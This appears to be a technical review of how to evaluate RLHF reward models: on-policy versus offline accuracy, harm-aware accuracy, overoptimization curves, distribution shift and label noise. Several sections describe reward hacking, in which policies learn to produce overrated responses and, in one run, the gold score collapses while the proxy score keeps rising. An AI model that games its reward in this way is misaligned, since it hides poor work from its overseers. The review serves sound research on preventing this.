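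The team then trained the policy against each reward model with RLOO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled response with other samples for the same prompt. The true reward rose much more slowly with the sixth model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained reward models even did better than ArmoRM's unaltered scores. With longer training, the gains from the trained reward models levelled off sooner, and the true reward could start to fall.

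The comparison with unaltered ArmoRM depends partly on how the researchers scaled the scores. They divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over all sampled responses to 500 prompts, so the reward variance is roughly the share of a model's total variation that lies between responses to the same prompt. For ArmoRM that share is only 0.256. The rest of its variation is between prompts and can't help the policy choose a response. Another stand-in for the true reward might have a larger share.

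### Does on-policy accuracy predict better than offline accuracy?

Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in four other settings, all with Pythia 1B. The table gives the rank correlation between each measure and the rise in true reward after one epoch. In the last column, the measure is an average of reward variance and both accuracies.

| Setting | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Offline accuracy | Variance and accuracy |
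|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.71 | 0.20 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.54 | 0.83 |
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned on UltraFeedback | 0.09 | 0.37 | −0.77 | 0.37 |
| Pythia 1B, different true reward | 0.60 | 0.77 | −0.60 | 0.71 |
| Pythia 1B, different score scaling | 0.31 | 0.54 | −0.37 | 0.71 |

On-policy accuracy beats offline accuracy in all five settings and beats reward variance in three of them. But each correlation is computed from only six reward models, and the last setting reuses the reward models from the second.

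In the first setting, reward variance and on-policy accuracy rank the five trained models identically, so they predict those models' results equally well by rank. The difference between 0.71 and 0.20 comes entirely from the artificial sixth model, which has perfect accuracy and shrunken gaps. This model proves that accuracy can fail as a guide, but it isn't evidence that ordinary reward models fail this way.

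A separate experiment is closer to the choice a developer faces because it used four public reward models and six starting policies. For each measure, the table, calculated from the published results, shows how much of the best available gain in true reward a developer would lose by choosing the highest-scoring reward model.

| Starting policy | Chosen by on-policy accuracy | Chosen by offline accuracy | Chosen by reward variance |
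|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, fine-tuned | 2% | 2% | 39% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0% or 13% (tie) | 0% | 14% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0% | 22% | 19% |
| Pythia 2.8B, fine-tuned | 22% | 22% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned | 0% | 9% | 11% |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0% | 8% | 5% |

Choosing a reward model by on-policy accuracy works best overall. Offline accuracy is the same for all six policies, so choosing by it always gives RM-Tulu-V2-8B, which was the best of the four reward models for one policy and the worst for two. Its full name suggests it was trained on UltraFeedback, which may have inflated its accuracy on UltraFeedback's stored responses. Choosing by reward variance alone works worst, and always gives RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four.

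The results come from only four reward models, and some of the differences, especially for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, are within the variation between runs. Still, they favour measuring accuracy on the policy's own outputs. They also show the limits of this measure, since on Pythia 2.8B the reward model with the highest on-policy accuracy lost more than a fifth of the available gain.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

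A second explanation for accuracy's weakness is that ranking errors differ in their effects. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues work out which responses gain probability during training. They give each response a logit, a number that sets its probability relative to the others. In the simplest case, where the responses share no features, the logit of response $y$ changes at the rate

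$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big),$$

where $V$ is the average score of the policy's current responses. A response gains ground only if it scores above this average, and common responses move faster than rare ones. Five kinds of error follow, with different effects.

| Effect | Error in the score | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | A poor response scores higher than the best one | None; the policy may learn to write the poor response |
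| Harmful | A poor response scores above the policy's initial average but below the best response | The policy starts out more likely to write it than the best response |
| Benign | A response gets a wrong score that is below the initial average | It is not the best response |
| Benign | A response gets a wrong score | The starting policy is very unlikely to write it |
| Beneficial | A mediocre response gets a low score | The policy starts out more likely to write it than the best response |

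"Mediocre" here means better than the policy's initial average but worse than the best response. One of the simulations shows why a low score for such a response can help. The policy starts with a 5% chance of writing the best response (true reward 1), a 50% chance of a mediocre one (0.8), and a 15% chance of each of three bad ones (−1), so the average true reward is 0. If the policy trains on the true reward, the mediocre response's logit initially grows at a rate of $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and the best response's at $0.05 \times 1 = 0.05$. The best response becomes less likely at first, and the policy stalls on the mediocre one.

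If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, the average score is −0.9, and only the best response scores above it. The policy then moves directly towards the best response. By the same formulas, the true reward falls slightly at first, because the policy moves away from a decent response before it has learned a better one. A developer who stopped training early would see only this drop and not the later improvement.

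Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre response can be arbitrarily long if the best response is rare enough at the start. Their theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a linear softmax policy, in which each response has a fixed list of features and training adjusts only the weights on them. If the mediocre and best responses share features, learning one can help the policy learn the other, and the mediocre response may do no harm.

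The claim that errors on rare responses are benign holds only for a limited time. Let $\mathcal{Z}$ be the set of wrongly scored responses, $\Delta$ the largest error, $B$ the greatest length of a feature vector and $T$ the training time. The policy stays within a distance $\epsilon$ of the one that the true reward would have produced if

$$\pi_0(\mathcal{Z}) \;\le\; \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}.$$

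With $B=1$, each additional unit of training time lowers the permitted probability by a factor of about 22,000. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that reinforcement learning will find a rare flaw and amplify it over a long training run.

Shang and colleagues found the stalling effect in a real language model. They trained Qwen3 1.7B to follow two instructions added to each prompt. When one instruction was much easier at the start, half credit for each could lead the policy to learn only the easy one. Giving credit only for following both sometimes worked better, although in about half of those runs the policy learned neither. For other pairs of instructions, half credit worked well despite a similar difference in difficulty.

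### Harm-aware accuracy

Shang and colleagues use these results to adjust the accuracy score. For pairs of responses, their harm-aware accuracy is

$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\Big\{r(x_i,y_{l,i}) < \max\big\{r(x_i,y_{w,i}),\,\bar V(x_i)\big\}\Big\},$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the average score of ten responses sampled from the policy. A pair now counts as correct if the rejected response scores below either the preferred response or the policy's average. Suppose the rejected response scores 1.0, the preferred one 0.5 and the policy's average response 2.0. The ranking is wrong, but the policy is unlikely to move towards the rejected response, so the metric excuses the error. It can be too lenient, because it also excuses a reward model that gives a very low score to an excellent response the policy ought to learn.

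To test the metric, Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, using RLOO and prompts from UltraFeedback. The policies had between 1 and 3 billion parameters, and the reward models scored between 30.6 and 84.1 on RewardBench 2. ArmoRM again supplied the true reward. They used ArmoRM to relabel UltraFeedback's stored responses to 500 of the training prompts, then measured the reward models' accuracy on those responses. They ran each combination three times and averaged the gains in true reward.

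The paper plots the rank correlations between accuracy and these gains. This report recalculates the values below from the paper's published tables, along with the share of the best gain that a developer would lose by choosing the reward model with the highest score.

| Policy | Correlation, plain accuracy | Correlation, harm-aware | Gain lost, plain accuracy | Gain lost, harm-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
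| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | 0.29 | 26% | 0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | 18% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.18 | 16% | 22% |
| Qwen3 1.7B Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 3% | 3% |

Harm-aware accuracy clearly does better than plain accuracy for the two Llama models but makes little difference for the others. On Qwen3 Base the two measures are almost identical, probably because an untuned model writes weak responses, so few of the stored responses score below its average and harm-aware accuracy excuses few errors. With 13 reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.55 to be clearly distinguishable from zero, and none of these does.

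Similar patterns appeared when the team used another dataset, another stand-in for the true reward, or a GPT model to compare each trained policy with its starting version. The improvement is probably real but too small to make the metric reliable for choosing a reward model.

A reward model's accuracy on stored responses can fail to predict how training with it will change a policy. InternLM2 1.8B Reward ranked 82.8% of the pairs correctly, close to the middle of the 13 reward models. Training with it produced the largest gain of the 13 for OLMo, but made Llama 3.2 1B far worse than when it started in all three runs. The GPT judge preferred that Llama policy to its starting version less than 1% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy did not predict this difference, at 85.4% for OLMo and 85.0% for Llama.

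Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the policies' gains less well than accuracy on the training prompts did, and its correlations with those gains were negative. RM-Gemma-2B, for example, had the lowest RewardBench 2 accuracy of the 13 reward models, at 38.7% with ArmoRM's labels, but produced the second-largest gains for both Llama 3.2 3B and OLMo. Shang and colleagues attribute the difference to the prompts. However, the benchmark's responses also came from other sources, so the comparison can't show that the prompts alone were the cause.

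Shang and colleagues also weighted each pair by the policy's length-adjusted probability of writing its responses, but this did not consistently improve either metric. If unlikely responses were the main reason that offline accuracy predicts poorly, giving them less weight should have helped. The result therefore gives little reason to expect that on-policy measurement will solve the prediction problem.

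This test is only indirect, however, because the responses still came from UltraFeedback, and these weights, like WPO's, don't turn them into a sample from the policy. Nobody measured accuracy on the outputs of the Llama policy that collapsed. Fresh comparisons of outputs from a checkpoint partway through that run might have revealed the problem.

### Why accuracy still matters

Developers who replaced accuracy with reward variance or harm-aware accuracy would still have to sample the current policy. Reward variance is defined on the policy's own responses, and harm-aware accuracy uses them to calculate the average score. Both measures change as the policy changes, so developers would have to recalculate them repeatedly, and neither gives a single figure suitable for a public leaderboard. Their practical advantage is that neither requires new labels, since reward variance uses none and harm-aware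 accuracy can use the stored ones.

But without labels, a developer can't tell whether large score gaps favor the better responses. When Razin and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B with RM-Gemma-2B, the reward model's own score rose by 0.583, but the true reward rose by only 0.094. With the more accurate GRM-Llama-3.2-3B, the score rose by only 0.288, but the true reward rose by 0.167. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward at a lower KL divergence, which keeps the policy closer to the responses developers have tested the reward model on.

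How much score gaps matter also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO, a widely used alternative to PPO, normally subtracts the average score for a prompt's samples from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation. Dividing all the scores for a prompt by 1,000 therefore barely changes the update. With two samples per prompt, the normalized scores are always 1 and −1, so the update depends only on which response scored higher, and that is what on-policy accuracy measures. The theorems on reward variance don't cover this kind of normalization.

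Razin and colleagues used GRPO to train Pythia 1B with two reward models that both had an on-policy accuracy of 70.0%, but the true reward rose by 0.131 with one and by 0.067 with the other. The two reward models may have made different kinds of error. Or their accuracies may have diverged as the policy changed, which the team could not have seen because they measured accuracy only at the start.

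## How far accuracy falls as the policy moves

In the experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model trained on stored pairs was already 17.5 points less accurate on the starting policy's responses than on stored ones. Measuring how much further accuracy falls during training is harder because every checkpoint needs new labels. Early studies made easier measurements, either of the true reward or of accuracy under a shift that no policy had caused.

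### True reward as a function of distance

In 2022, Gao and colleagues plotted the gold model's score against the distance the policy had moved, which they measured as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. With the starting policy's score set to zero, two formulas fit the curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ controls the early gain and $\beta$ controls how soon it disappears. Their values differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-N peak at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gold score returns to zero at four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the score returns to zero at $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the peak's KL divergence. A reinforcement-learning policy whose score peaks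 at 20 nats would therefore be no better than its starting point at about 148 nats.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from data with $N$ up to 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence, and it still predicted well when they tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$, or 10 nats. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped substantially, while making four passes over the same ones had no benefit. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

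They also suspected that two proxies with the same loss on held-out pairs would withstand optimization equally well, whatever their size and training data. They found weak evidence for this, which gives some support to offline measurement. A developer could use held-out loss to choose the reward model that better withstands optimization, but would still need to find out where the decline begins.

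The gold score can fall while the proxy still ranks most pairs correctly, if its mistakes involve large score gaps, so these curves don't measure accuracy. Overoptimization also occurs in DPO policies, even though they use no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to policies trained with DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of a gold score. The formula's error is half that of a quadratic curve.

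More training data delays the problem only a little. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $M$ is the number of training comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed for the policy. Once $K$ exceeds a multiple of $\log M$, moving the policy further brings no benefit. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the maximum gain by only about 12%. Their formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in their experiments, though these also used a gold model's labels.

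### Shifts that no policy caused

In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured a public reward model's accuracy on human-labelled comparisons from the summarization project after machine-translating the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy. The model's confidence on a pair with margin $m$ is $\sigma(|m|)$, and a calibrated model is right on 80% of the pairs where its confidence is 80%.

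| Posts | Summaries | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Reward-model accuracy fell by 6.6 points on unfamiliar responses but by only 2 points on unfamiliar prompts. Part of the drop may come from translation errors, which can spoil the preferred summary without changing its label.

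LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted and replaced words at random to vary the size of the shift. With a few edits, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident, but after many edits confidence fell too and calibration recovered. If this pattern holds for policies, the scores are most misleading when the outputs are still fairly close to the training data and look normal to a developer.

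One proposed warning signal, $-\log(e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)})$, needs only the reward model's scores for the two responses. It rises as the scores fall, and a high value suggests unfamiliar text. Given one translated and one English pair of summaries, the signal is higher for the translated pair about 73% of the time. It seems poorly suited to reinforcement learning, however, because a policy that learns to write overrated responses raises its scores and so makes its text look more familiar.

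Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with the rewards implied by DPO policies. They fine-tuned each of three language models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on each of three preference datasets. They then tested each fine-tuned model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets. People had labelled four of the six datasets, and GPT-4 had labelled the other two. Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training dataset, the accuracy of the explicit reward models fell from 76.6% on the held-out pairs to 66.3% on the other datasets. The accuracy of the implied rewards fell from 76.7% to 63.5%.

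Lin and colleagues found that, under distribution shift, the implied reward was less accurate than the explicit one by 3% on average and 7% at most. The fall in accuracy from familiar to unfamiliar data is several times larger than that gap. Some of this fall could come from harder test sets, an effect that can be removed by comparing different reward models on the same test set. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless pairs, an explicit 2-billion-parameter model trained on that dataset scored 70.4%, while models trained on Chatbot Arena votes and on UltraFeedback scored 54.2% and 58.0%. Across the six comparisons of this kind, the average loss is about 10 points.

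One of the six shows no loss of accuracy. On Chatbot Arena votes, the model trained on UltraFeedback scored 74.4% and the one trained on Arena votes scored 74.1%. UltraFeedback is about 15 times larger, which may have made up for the mismatch.

Lin and colleagues also had two versions of Llama 3 8B, one from before several rounds of DPO and one from after, answer UltraFeedback prompts, and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The implied reward again did worse than the explicit one. These responses resemble a real policy's outputs, but neither Llama model had trained against the reward models under test. After two rounds of further training in which the reward model labelled the policy's new responses, the length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model and to 11.1% with the implied one.

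### Why optimization finds the worst errors

Translating the responses alters all of them, whether the reward model overrates or underrates them. Policy training, by contrast, favours responses that score highly, which may be because they are good or because the reward model overrates them. The policy therefore learns to produce overrated responses, even if the reward model's errors average zero on randomly chosen responses.

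Gao and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case. Suppose the score is the true reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and both are normally distributed with mean zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \text{score} = s] = s\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

If the true reward and the error both have variance 1, then on average half of a high score is error. The winner of best-of-16 scores about 2.5 on average, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error.

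Selection also lowers accuracy. In this example, the reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, but only about 66% of pairs of independent best-of-16 winners. The winners' scores are close together, so errors more often determine their order. A random shift that doubled the variance of the errors would lower accuracy to about 70% and leave the average error at zero. Best-of-16 lowers accuracy further than that, even though the reward model and the model writing the candidates are unchanged.

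With errors of this kind, the true reward would keep rising with the score, only more slowly. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so some errors must be worse. The rare, greatly overrated responses discussed under best-of-N are an example. If one response in 1,000 is bad but outscores all the others, best-of-512 picks a bad response 40% of the time.

### Accuracy during a training run

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) tracked on-policy accuracy throughout training. They trained each proxy on about 116,000 pairs of the starting policy's summaries, labeled by a gold model. Every 50 steps, they checked how often the proxy and the gold model ranked the current policy's summaries in the same order. The baseline algorithm was Dr.GRPO, a version of GRPO that does not divide scores by their standard deviation.

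With Pythia 1B as both policy and proxy, the proxy's accuracy fell towards 50% at high KL divergence and averaged 52.9% over 2,000 steps. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed. The policy's win rate against human-written summaries peaked at 55.8% and had fallen to 21.0% by the end. Noisy labels can't explain the fall in accuracy, because one gold model judged every pair, but the pairs may have become closer in quality and so harder to rank.

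A KL divergence of 100 nats is extreme, more than five times that of the final policies in the 2020 summarization project if both teams computed it the same way. Accuracy averaged 65.8% in a run with Qwen2.5 1.5B that lasted only 500 steps and had a KL penalty ten times as strong.

Ono and colleagues also compared Pythia reward models with 1 and 2.8 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate at first, but the smaller one lost accuracy much faster, and the team concludes that small reward models lose accuracy sooner. The comparison is confounded because the larger reward model was paired with a larger policy, the KL penalty was half as strong in the larger run, and GPT-4.1 Nano replaced an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model as the gold standard.

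Another of their runs suggests that size is not the whole explanation. A 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained against a 1-billion-parameter reward model ended with a win rate of 87.3%, again with GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold model. Gao and colleagues provide better evidence for the effect of size, because they varied the proxy while keeping the policy and the gold model fixed.

Reward-model accuracy depends on the training method as well as on how far the policy moves. Ono and colleagues propose SignCert-PO, a method that uses each response's advantage, which is its score minus the average for the same prompt. The sign of the advantage determines whether training makes the response more or less likely. SignCert-PO calculates how far the reward model's final layer would have to change to flip that sign. If a small change is enough, it shrinks or reverses the response's effect on the update. With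 SignCert-PO, accuracy stayed around 60% and was higher than with Dr.GRPO at the same KL divergence. The final win rate was 60.0%.

High on-policy accuracy can also mean that the policy has learned little. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the most cautious setting of SignCert-PO raised average accuracy from 65.8% to 71.7% but lowered the win rate from 66.9% to 53.6%. A developer comparing training methods therefore needs to look at both accuracy and policy quality.

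### A reward that stayed calibrated

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, found no such decline. Their reward is a 26-billion-parameter judge's estimate of the probability that the final answer to a mathematical problem is correct. They calibrated the judge by fitting two parameters to 1,024 labelled answers from four other language models, and then froze it. A policy based on Qwen3 1.7B wrote 25,600 answers over 100 training steps. The researchers labelled each answer using an answer key, which played no part in the reward.

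The judge's calibration error on these answers was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that took its probabilities from the same underlying model's next-token predictions. The average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so the policy had not learned to inflate the reward. The policy's accuracy on MATH500, a standard test, rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, almost exactly the same gain as when the answer key was used as the reward.

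The calibrated judge also ranked answers well. It scored a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one 95.6% of the time, compared with 94.3% for the other judge. Many of these comparisons involve answers to different problems, which makes them easier than the pairs used to measure on-policy accuracy. When only one of eight answers to a problem was right, the calibrated judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing.

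Mathematics with an answer key is a favourable case because a new tone or a longer explanation can't make a wrong answer right. In ordinary chat, people's preferences may depend on both tone and length, and a policy can exploit a reward model that weighs them wrongly. The run was also short, at 100 steps compared with the 2,000 in which Ono and colleagues saw Pythia collapse. Average answer length grew from 837 to 1,056 tokens, so the policy had changed, but it had little time to find and amplify a rare flaw.

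The experiment also does not show that calibration prevented exploitation. The comparison judge was less well calibrated, yet it also stayed below the true accuracy, by 0.09 to 0.13. Both judges were about 15 times the size of the policy, which may have protected them from exploitation. Agnihotri and Kapoor ran each condition once, and they call for tests with larger policies and more seeds.

The calibration was less accurate in Agnihotri and Kapoor's second experiment, in which they trained the policy for 50 steps on only the 1,758 problems it had mostly failed. The judge's average probability was then 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9% to 10%, so the policy was not learning to get more wrong answers accepted. Agnihotri and Kapoor think the two calibration parameters, fitted on problems of mixed difficulty, did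 not carry over to hard ones. They recommend refitting them on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems.

### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

Retraining the reward model during policy training can prevent the collapse. When Ono and colleagues combined Dr.GRPO with the retraining method based on importance weights, Pythia 1B's final win rate was 57.6% instead of 21.0%. They ran the combination only once.

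Retraining can also reinforce the reward model's errors, as Gauthier and colleagues argue, and they derive their proposed penalty from the following comparison. Ordinary policy training maximizes only the current score $r$. A policy that also took account of its effect on the reward model's retraining would maximize

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \big\langle \bar g,\, I(x,y)\big\rangle.$$

Here $I(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's parameters when response $y$ gets slightly more weight in the reward model's training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which those parameters must move to raise the policy's average score. If the reward model learns from known true values $U(x,y)$ with a squared-error loss, and we consider only a response's effect on its own score, the second term is proportional to $-(r-U)\,\|\nabla r\|^2$, where the gradient is with respect to the reward model's parameters.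 This term is negative for overrated responses and positive for underrated ones, so it would make the policy avoid responses whose scores are about to fall, which the policy otherwise moves toward.

The simulations suggest why this can do lasting harm even though new labels would expose the overrated responses. In each of 4,000 rounds, Gauthier and colleagues added five new samples and trained a small neural network as the reward model on only the 50 most recent. The policy first approached the best output and then drifted away. A network too small to fit the true reward everywhere probably becomes less accurate in one region as it corrects another, and the policy then moves toward the new errors. Increasing the network's capacity helped considerably. Keeping old comparisons may help too, since Meta's chat reward models trained on all earlier batches remained accurate on those batches.

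The evidence from language models is more limited. Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 1B for 500 rounds against a reward model whose final layer they kept updating, using preferences from another Llama model. On 817 test questions, a Qwen model preferred the policy trained with their correction to the standard one in 63.2% of non-tied comparisons. But this version used the simulated judge when choosing responses, so some of its advantage may come from extra information. A version without access to the judge won 242 comparisons, lost 201 and tied 374. The published one-sided p-value for this result is 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.06.

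### Size, speed and the source of the labels

Guessing scores 50%, so a fall from 72% to 66% removes more than a quarter of the reward model's advantage over guessing. The last column of this table shows how much of that advantage was lost.

| Study | Data for the second figure | Labels | Accuracy | Advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeVine and colleagues | Translated summaries | Human | 72.3% → 65.7% | 30% |
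| Lin and colleagues, explicit | Other datasets | Human and GPT-4 | 76.6% → 66.3% | 39% |
| Lin and colleagues, implied by DPO | Other datasets | Human and GPT-4 | 76.7% → 63.5% | 49% |
| Razin and colleagues | Starting policy's outputs | Reward model | 76.2% → 58.7% | 67% |
| Nie and colleagues | Next month's batch | Human | 72.5% → 57.2% | 68% |

The largest fall measured with human labels, in Meta's chat data, happened within a single month, and accuracy barely changed afterwards. In Ono and colleagues' simulation, accuracy fell as the policy moved further away. These patterns don't support a general rule that accuracy falls by a fixed number of points per nat. A change of dataset or prompts can remove most of a reward model's advantage at once, while continued optimization gradually reduces it at a rate that depends on the reward model, the KL penalty and the direction in which the policy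 moves.

Almost all the evidence on continued optimization uses simulated labels. Gao, Ono, Gauthier and their colleagues all used a model as the judge, as did *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), which repeated the whole cycle of data collection, reward modelling and policy training. The human-labelled results in the table come from translations, other datasets and mixed batches, so none of them shows how one fixed reward model's accuracy changes as a policy is trained against it.

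Simulated labels can hide flaws that the gold model shares with the proxy, but they can also exaggerate the fall in accuracy. If the gold model becomes unreliable on strange outputs, some of the proxy's apparent errors may be the gold model's. Ono and colleagues partly checked for this by having two other models judge the finished Pythia policies. The Dr.GRPO policy's win rate was 21.0% with the original judge, 28.6% with GPT-4.1 Nano and 13.3% with Gemma 3 27B. All three judges rated it far below the SignCert-PO policy, so the collapse is unlikely to be one judge's mistake. Human labels might still show it starting earlier or later than a gold model's labels do.

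## What happens when the loss on stored pairs is nearly zero

Once a reward model scores the preferred response far above the other, that pair has almost no further effect on training. If the log is full of such pairs, the loss is low and offline accuracy is high, but the reward model may still have learned little that helps it choose between two similar responses from the current policy.

### How the gradient fades

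The derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\log\big(1+e^{-m}\big) = \frac{-e^{-m}}{1+e^{-m}} = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big).$$

The minus sign means training raises the margin. The size of the derivative, $1-\sigma(m)$, is the probability the reward model assigns to the opposite verdict.

| Margin | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 3.05 | 0.953 |
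| 0 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |

A pair at margin 5 has about one seventy-fifth of the gradient weight of a pair at margin 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this weighting as implicit hard-example mining, because training concentrates on pairs that the reward model ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally.

A pair's influence also depends on how different its two responses look to the network. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyze the usual design, in which a linear layer turns the network's final representation $h$ of a response into a score. The gradient for that layer has size

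$$\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\|h_w-h_l\|,$$

where $h_w$ and $h_l$ represent the preferred and the rejected response. Among pairs with nearly equal margins, the measured gradients of the whole network also grew with this distance. RewardBench's Reasoning pairs, in which a single mistake may separate two solutions, had the smallest distances and the weakest gradients.

One small gradient step on the linear layer raises the pair's own margin in proportion to $(1-\sigma(m))\|h_w-h_l\|^2$. If the representations stay fixed and a pair trains alone from a margin of 0, the time it needs to reach margin $m$ is proportional to

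$$\frac{e^m+m-1}{\|h_w-h_l\|^2}.$$

Reaching a margin of 1 takes 2.7 units of training, a margin of 3 takes 22, and a margin of 5 takes 152. A pair whose responses are half as far apart takes four times as long to reach the same margin, so its margin is only 1.6 when the first pair's reaches 3.

Responses from a strong model and a weak one tend to differ in length, layout and fluency as well as correctness. Many logged pairs share these differences and push the parameters in the same direction, so their margins grow together. The margins become large early in training, and after that the pairs have almost no effect on the reward model. Two samples from one policy are usually more similar and produce weak updates even if the reward model ranks them wrongly.

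### When wrong labels supply the gradient

The pairs that keep their influence are those on which the reward model disagrees with the label. In human data, many of these labels are mistakes. Suppose that 95% of pairs have a margin of 3, and the other 5% are mislabelled and have a margin of −3. Their contributions to the total gradient magnitude are

$$0.95\times0.047 \approx 0.045 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.05\times0.953 \approx 0.048.$$

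The mislabelled pairs supply 51% of the total. If the margins were 5 and −5, they would supply 89%.

The effect on further training depends on whether the reward model can distinguish the mislabelled pairs from the rest. If it can't, the gradients from the two groups cancel when the margins reach $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.94$. The reward model then correctly gives each label a 95% chance of being right, and the average loss is 0.20. To reduce the loss further, the model has to memorize peculiarities of individual mislabelled pairs, and it may then overrate other responses that share them.

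A training loss well below the level that label noise allows suggests that the reward model has memorized training pairs. Labels from Anthropic's crowdworkers are roughly 75% reliable. If that were true of every pair, the lowest loss without memorization would be 0.56. Memorizing training pairs does not help on held-out ones, so a held-out loss near zero requires labels that are almost perfectly predictable. Such labels come from very easy comparisons, or from a gold model that the reward model has learned to imitate.

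In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) looked for doubtful labels in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and averaged the ten margins on each pair. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, even though all ten models had trained on them. One pair of answers about studying for a test averaged −5.86, so its gradient was still 99.7% of the maximum.

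The team then compared the labels on held-out pairs with GPT-4's choices. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the labels among the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54.4% among pairs with averages near zero, and 16.4% among the 500 with the lowest. GPT-4 may share some of the reward models' biases, so the disagreement may not all be human error.

Next they sorted the training data by average margin and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set, but flipping the labels in those tenths made the data useful. Models trained on the next two tenths scored at about chance.

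Training on the tenth of the pairs with the highest margins produced a good reward model, though not the best one. Its training loss fell quickly to zero while its validation loss rose. Wang, Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had learned surface patterns. The losses alone don't prove that, because growing overconfidence also raises the validation loss. But softening the labels improved the model's performance on held-out pairs, which suggests that it had been learning poor features as well as becoming overconfident.

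A reward model can score well on noisy held-out labels and still do worse on cleaner ones. Reward models trained on the full data with its original labels did best on the original validation set. Their accuracy fluctuated on pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled and on pairs where GPT-4's label matched the original, while models trained with corrected or softened labels were steadier and more accurate overall. In PPO runs without a KL penalty, the policy's KL divergence rose abruptly late in training with the reward models trained on original labels and steadily with the others.

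### Telling the writers apart

Suppose every logged pair sets a strong model against a weak one, and people prefer the strong model's response 95% of the time. A reward model could give 3 points to anything in the strong model's style and 0 to anything in the weak model's. It would reach 95% accuracy and a loss of 0.20 on these pairs without having learned anything else about quality. Two responses from one policy share a style, so they would get equal scores, and the reward model's accuracy in comparing them would be no better than chance.

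The 5% of pairs that the weak model wins have a margin of −3, the same as the mislabelled pairs above. Some of them are probably mislabelled too. The others are among the most informative pairs in the log, because they show that people care about something besides the usual difference between the two models.

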